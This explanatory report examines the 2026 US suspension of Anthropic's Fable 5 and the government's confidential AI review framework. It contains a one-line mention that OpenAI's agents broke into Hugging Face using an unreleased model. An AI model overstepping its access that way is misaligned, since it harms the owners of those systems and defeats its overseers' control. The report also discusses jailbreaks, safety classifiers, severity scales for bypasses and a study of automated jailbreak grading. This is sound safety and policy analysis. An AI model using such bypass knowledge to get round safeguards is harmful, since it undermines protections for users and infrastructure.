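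The version with fewer safeguards therefore came back first. That makes sense if the government was worried about who could use the model, because a government-approved hospital network using Mythos 5 is a smaller risk than an anonymous customer who can bypass Fable 5's safeguards.

#### The government's account

Officials explained the decision only briefly in public. Bove reported that the administration feared hostile actors could get past the safeguards. SiliconANGLE's *White House invites AI companies to review its new AI safety framework* (2026) added that the administration was worried foreign adversaries might use Fable 5 against US companies and infrastructure. Bove, citing Politico, also reported that the administration had asked Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had resisted. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote on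 26 June, in a letter quoted in *Fable's Return and Fallout*, that the negotiations had yielded "significant progress" and that Anthropic was committed to working on standards for security assessments.

#### Anthropic's account

Anthropic disputed that the finding justified the order. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same day, the company said the government had given it only verbal evidence, and that the request essentially asked the model to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. It said the vulnerabilities it had seen were few, minor and already known.

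Anthropic later reported that Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the open-weight Kimi K2.7 could find the same vulnerabilities. It also reported that every model it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit demonstration. If so, attackers who lost access to Fable 5 could still use other models to find these vulnerabilities and write the demonstration.

The comparison has two weaknesses. Anthropic ran it on its own product while that product was off the market. It also covered only what the Amazon researchers had obtained, and someone else might have obtained more by using the same technique on a more important program. Anthropic maintained that the technique exposed no ability unique to Mythos-class models. An evaluator could test this by applying the technique to flaws that Mythos 5 can exploit and weaker models can't, then counting how many of them Fable 5 can exploit.

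#### The critics' account

Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the decision "entirely arbitrary" because the government had not based it on formal testing or an agreed threshold. The article also objected that the order came after release, when customers already depended on the model. The government was in a separate dispute with Anthropic, which had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare, so outsiders found it hard to tell whether safety was the real motive.

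The legal basis was also doubtful. Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) explained that the order stretched laws about transferring sensitive technology to cover merely using a model. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog also found that these rules were a strained fit. In May 2025, the administration had itself rescinded the rule that would have created a control category for model weights.

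Even some critics accept that a government may need such a power. Anthropic said that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in law. The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, conceded in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the action against Anthropic's models may have been legitimate. On the published evidence, removing Fable 5 from every customer seems out of proportion to the Amazon finding, but the government has not published its own evidence.

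### Why the same request can help attack and defence

Suppose an engineer at the company that makes the water utility's gateway gives a model the gateway's code and asks it to fix any security flaws. The model finds the mistake that lets certain requests skip the password check, explains it, and corrects the code. The engineer ships the correction as a patch.

A criminal with a copy of the same code could make the same request and get the same answer. The criminal would ignore the corrected version and read the explanation, which shows where the gateway is weak. Even without an explanation, the correction would reveal the flaw to whoever asked for it.

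Code that demonstrates an exploit brings an attacker closer to carrying out an attack, but defenders use it too. Reports backed by a working attack need less checking, as AISI found on its own cloud platform. A safeguard that blocks all demonstrations would therefore leave defenders with more false reports to sort through.

The two requests differ mainly in who is asking and what that person does next. A filter that processes only the conversation can't determine either, but it can detect clues. For example, a request to take control of a named company's live server is much more suspicious than a request to check a file for mistakes.

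### GPT-5.6's limited preview

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June, two weeks after the directive to Anthropic. At the government's request, it first released the model only to a small group of trusted partners whose participation it had disclosed to the government. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and said that OpenAI was trying to make the model generally available as fast as it could. Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had approved a broad launch, according to the Center for American Progress.

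This caused much less disruption than the Fable 5 suspension, because no customer had yet built anything on GPT-5.6. The think tank argues that the request was voluntary in name only, since OpenAI had just seen what happened to Anthropic. That is plausible, but OpenAI was already willing to stage some releases. CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* says the company had previewed an earlier model, GPT-5.5 Cyber, to selected companies and agencies through the Daybreak programme.

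Twelve days of early access can help only some defenders. Maintainers took an average of two weeks to patch the serious flaws that Mythos Preview found, so a software maker might just have had time to fix the first few. A utility that updates its controllers once a year would probably have gained nothing.

The episode also showed how little the order had settled. In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (2026), the policy consultant Michelle De Mooy points out that nobody had defined when the review period starts, what justifies extending it, or what happens when it runs out. She recommends that a developer be free to release the model when the period ends unless the government invokes a specific legal power and states its reasons.

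### How safeguards enter an assessment

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model, so they would get the same test score with safeguards off, but they pose different risks. An assessment of a released product therefore also has to determine how much of the model's ability users can still access with the safeguards on, and who can obtain a version with fewer safeguards.

#### The safety margin

Besides refusal training and monitoring, Anthropic uses classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that read requests and replies and block the ones that look harmful. When a classifier blocks a request to Fable 5, the weaker Opus 4.8 answers instead.

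Some harmful requests look harmless, so Anthropic sets the classifiers to block many requests that are probably fine. It calls this a safety margin and made Fable 5's much larger than that of any earlier model. Suppose customers make 100,000 security requests a day, 100 of them from attackers. A narrow margin might block 90 of the attackers' requests and 1,000 harmless ones. A wide margin might block 99 and 10,000. The wide margin stops nine more requests from attackers but blocks 9,000 more from everyone else, or 1,000 for each attack request stopped. (These figures are invented.)

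That trade-off may be justified if one successful request could help shut down a power grid, but not if it yields a minor flaw that any model could find. After the Amazon report, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The company acknowledged that the classifier also flags harmless coding and debugging requests more often. According to Anthropic, researchers at CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

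A 99% success rate against one known technique says little about techniques that nobody has reported. Before the launch, the US government, AISI, private firms and Anthropic's own staff had spent thousands of hours in total trying to break Fable 5's safeguards. None of them found a universal jailbreak, a single method that unlocks a wide range of harmful abilities. (A jailbreak is any technique for getting round a model's safeguards.)

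If the testers spent 3,000 hours, and people discover universal jailbreaks at a steady average rate of one per 1,000 hours, the testers would still have had a 5% chance of finding none (e⁻³ ≈ 0.05), so the tests can't confidently rule out a slightly lower rate. Two hundred equally skilled outsiders could put in 1,000 hours in a day by working five hours each. Anthropic expects somebody to find a universal jailbreak eventually. This is one reason it keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days, so that it can detect and stop attacks that get through.

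#### Access for verified defenders

Safeguards set with a wide margin block many of the things that security teams need to do. Some developers therefore use tiered access, giving vetted organisations a version with fewer safeguards, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5 and OpenAI with GPT-5.5 Cyber. Vetting also provides information that a classifier lacks about who is making a request. A request to find flaws in a gateway is much less worrying if it comes from the gateway's maker.

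The restricted tier also gives attackers a new way to reach the model, which is to steal a trusted organisation's login. If each of 100 organisations has a 1% chance a year of losing control of an account, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%. Adding organisations gives more defenders access to the model but raises this risk, so an assessment of the restricted tier should cover the partners' account security and monitoring as well as the model.

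The choice of partners also affects who benefits. Under the executive order, CISA must make covered models available, where appropriate, to operators such as local utilities. But a utility with one part-time engineer may struggle to show that it can keep such a model secure. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) notes that the government has published no criteria for trusted partners, and proposes that NIST define them by the function an organisation performs. A small utility could then at least find out whether it qualifies.

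### Judging a bypass by the harm it enables

The dispute over Fable 5 was partly about whether every successful bypass is serious. Anthropic distinguishes three kinds of jailbreak. A minor one gets the model to do something the classifiers block only as a precaution, a narrow harmful one unlocks a specific dangerous behaviour, and a universal one unlocks a class of dangerous behaviours. The company considered the Amazon finding minor.

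With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, Anthropic has started to develop a common severity scale based on four questions:

1. How far does the bypass take a user beyond what existing tools, including weaker models, can do?
2. For how many different attack tasks does it work?
3. How much human effort does it take to turn the result into an attack?
4. How easily can somebody obtain the technique?

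*Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (Riegler, Schwall and colleagues, 2026) reports that a draft of the scale runs from 0 to 4. A bypass scores 0 if a public tool could produce an equivalent result in a reasonable time, with an equivalent scaffold and no extra expert help. Based on Anthropic's evidence, the Amazon finding would score 0.

A common scale would let governments and developers argue about evidence rather than whether any bypass is acceptable. But the scale measures each bypass against existing tools, so as public models improve, bypasses that once scored high will score zero, even if they still cause harm. The companies writing the scale also sell the models that will be scored on it, so a government would be wise to check their scores.

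#### When the grader is wrong

Evaluators who try thousands of bypasses rarely have time to read every reply, so they often use another model to decide which attempts succeeded. Riegler and colleagues tested how misleading this grading can be. They had five copies of a very small model produce 225 attacks on each of two older models, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4. The attacks sought a phishing email, help hacking into a computer and instructions for explosives. The two older models graded each other's replies, and one of the researchers then read every reply graded as a success.

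| Result | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Successful, according to the automated grader | 137 of 225 (60.9%) | 90 of 225 (40.0%) |
| Contained actionable harmful content, according to a person | 103 of 225 (45.8%) | 0 of 225 |

Claude looked about two-thirds as vulnerable as GPT-4o in the automated scores, but the manual check confirmed no failures for Claude and more than a hundred for GPT-4o. The grader had often misclassified refusals as cooperation because they followed the requested format, even though they withheld the content. This error was much more common with one model than with the other, so evaluators can't correct for it by subtracting the same percentage from every score.

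Claude's zero is not certain, because one person read each reply once and kept no record of the individual decisions, so nobody can check them. The researchers therefore also had three automated graders apply a published set of rules to the replies. The two that scored every reply rated 43% and 44% of GPT-4o's replies as harmful, against 12% and 5% of Claude's. The rules give credit for partial help, which the manual check did not. The large difference between the models is therefore well supported, but Claude's true rate may be a few per cent. Only one of the three tasks involved breaking into a computer, and both models are out of date, so the study is better evidence about graders than about cyber risk today.

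Automated tests can also understate risk. Riegler and colleagues cite other research in which small models seemed safe in simple tests but often failed against attacks tailored to them. A count of successful bypasses is therefore a poor reason to withdraw or approve a model unless someone has examined what the replies would let an attacker do.

A second experiment shows how easily evaluators can credit a model with what its scaffold did. A system built around a very small model found all nine flaws researchers had planted in a program. Without the system's hand-written parts, the same model found no flaws that the testers could confirm by crashing the program, though it correctly pointed to the faulty line for two. Riegler and colleagues conclude that whoever builds a system around a model should have a duty to assess that system. This would close a gap in the US order, which covers only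 models, but it would be hard to enforce against criminals who build their own scaffolds.

### The framework of August

A White House official told Axios on 3 August that the agencies had finished the voluntary framework by their deadline (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. The official would not describe the framework's contents, and said that their being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". The public therefore knows about the framework only from people who attended a White House meeting on 4 August or heard about the meeting.

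Sources told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the framework defines a covered frontier model as one that is closed-source, has state-of-the-art capabilities and poses national security risks. The framework does not clearly define the last two conditions. Officials from several offices take part in the review. The model stays in a high-security environment, and detailed logs record who uses it. The government also encouraged companies to submit models that are nearly ready for release.

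A nearly finished model is the right one to test safeguards on, because earlier versions may not have them yet. But companies often use a model internally for months before releasing it. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) reports that an unreleased model was involved when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. A review shortly before launch could come too late to prevent such an accident. The framework would limit employees' access to a model during the review. Nolan takes "employees" to mean the developer's own staff, in which case the framework would limit internal use during the month of review but not before it.

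#### Open models

The framework leaves out open-weight models and states that nothing in it restricts them after release, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). A voluntary American programme could do little about Chinese developers in any case. One consultant told Axios that it "was never going to be the right tool" for Chinese models such as Kimi K3.

The exclusion still matters for American developers who publish their weights. Nobody can recall published weights, so the month before release is the last chance to act on a bad test result. Nolan reports that people in the industry disagree about who benefits. Developers of open models avoid a review, but customers may prefer closed models that seem to have government approval.

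The gap became more important in November, when Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which had roughly matched Mythos 5 in AISI's tests. American agencies can still test such a model once it is public, as CAISI did with Kimi K3, but by then they learn how dangerous it is at about the same time as attackers do.

Officials told companies at the August meeting that they were considering extending the framework to open-weight models, according to Mitchell (2026) in *SCOOP*.

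### Secret tests and public thresholds

The government keeps the tests, the threshold for a covered model, and the framework's procedures secret. The reasons for secrecy are much stronger for the tests than for the other two.

Once a test is published, its questions can end up in a model's training data, and a developer can deliberately train a model to do well or badly on them. A government test may also contain working exploits for systems that are still in use. *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* (Hickok, 2026) criticizes the order but acknowledges that secrecy stops adversaries from working out which exploits the government can detect.

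Secrecy about the threshold is harder to justify. De Mooy points out that the US government has long published the key lengths at which encryption products need an export licence, while keeping its methods of assessing those products classified. It could probably publish a threshold for AI models too. An ability such as automating an attack is harder to express as a number, but developers already publish their own thresholds in words without revealing their tests.

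Critics mainly worry that nobody outside the government can check whether it applies its threshold evenly. Suppose a model counts as covered if it completes at least 6 of 10 runs on a secret network, and two companies submit models that each have a true success rate of 50%. Each model has a 38% chance of being covered, and the chance that one is covered and the other isn't is 47%. The rejected company might suspect favouritism when the cause was chance, and only someone who knew the number of runs and the results could tell which it was.

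The Federation of American Scientists objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides who meets it, so no outside expert can catch mistakes. It proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, act as independent assessors. These centres already have secure facilities and don't depend on money from AI developers. But they rely on government contracts, many of them with the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, so they would be better at catching technical errors than at resisting political pressure.

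The Center for American Progress is more concerned about deliberate abuse. It warns that a president could use secret criteria to approve one company's model and hold back a competitor's, or to give early access to political allies. It offers no evidence that this has happened. The framework was still unpublished in October, when the legal website Lawfare published *The Many Open Questions* (Conner 2026). In it, Adam Conner, who also wrote the Center's article, asks which models the framework covers and whether developers may share them with foreign governments. Similar complaints come from the other side of politics. Nolan quotes Adam Thierer of R Street, a free-market think tank, who called the arrangement a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime".

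Secrecy is hardest to justify for the procedures, because disclosing how long a review takes or how to appeal reveals nothing about an exploit. Axios' *Scoop* (2026), a September article, reported that attendees at the August meeting could not photograph the document and that the framework has no process for telling the public about incidents involving unreleased models. De Mooy recommends publishing at least the number of models reviewed each year, how long the reviews took and how they ended.

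AISI has shown that an evaluator can disclose a lot without revealing its tests. It kept the Zero Energy network private but published the number of runs, the costs and the conditions that had made the attack easier, so readers could judge how much to trust the result. It also disclosed an accident in its own testing.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the NSA. A model's score on Zero Energy doesn't automatically place it under government review, so developers have less reason to train a model to score just below a certain level. The NSA's tests may also draw on intelligence about foreign attackers, which AISI doesn't have to protect in its reports. The NSA could still state how many runs it used or how uncertain a result was. CAISI published this kind of information in the Kimi K3 assessment it conducted with AISI.
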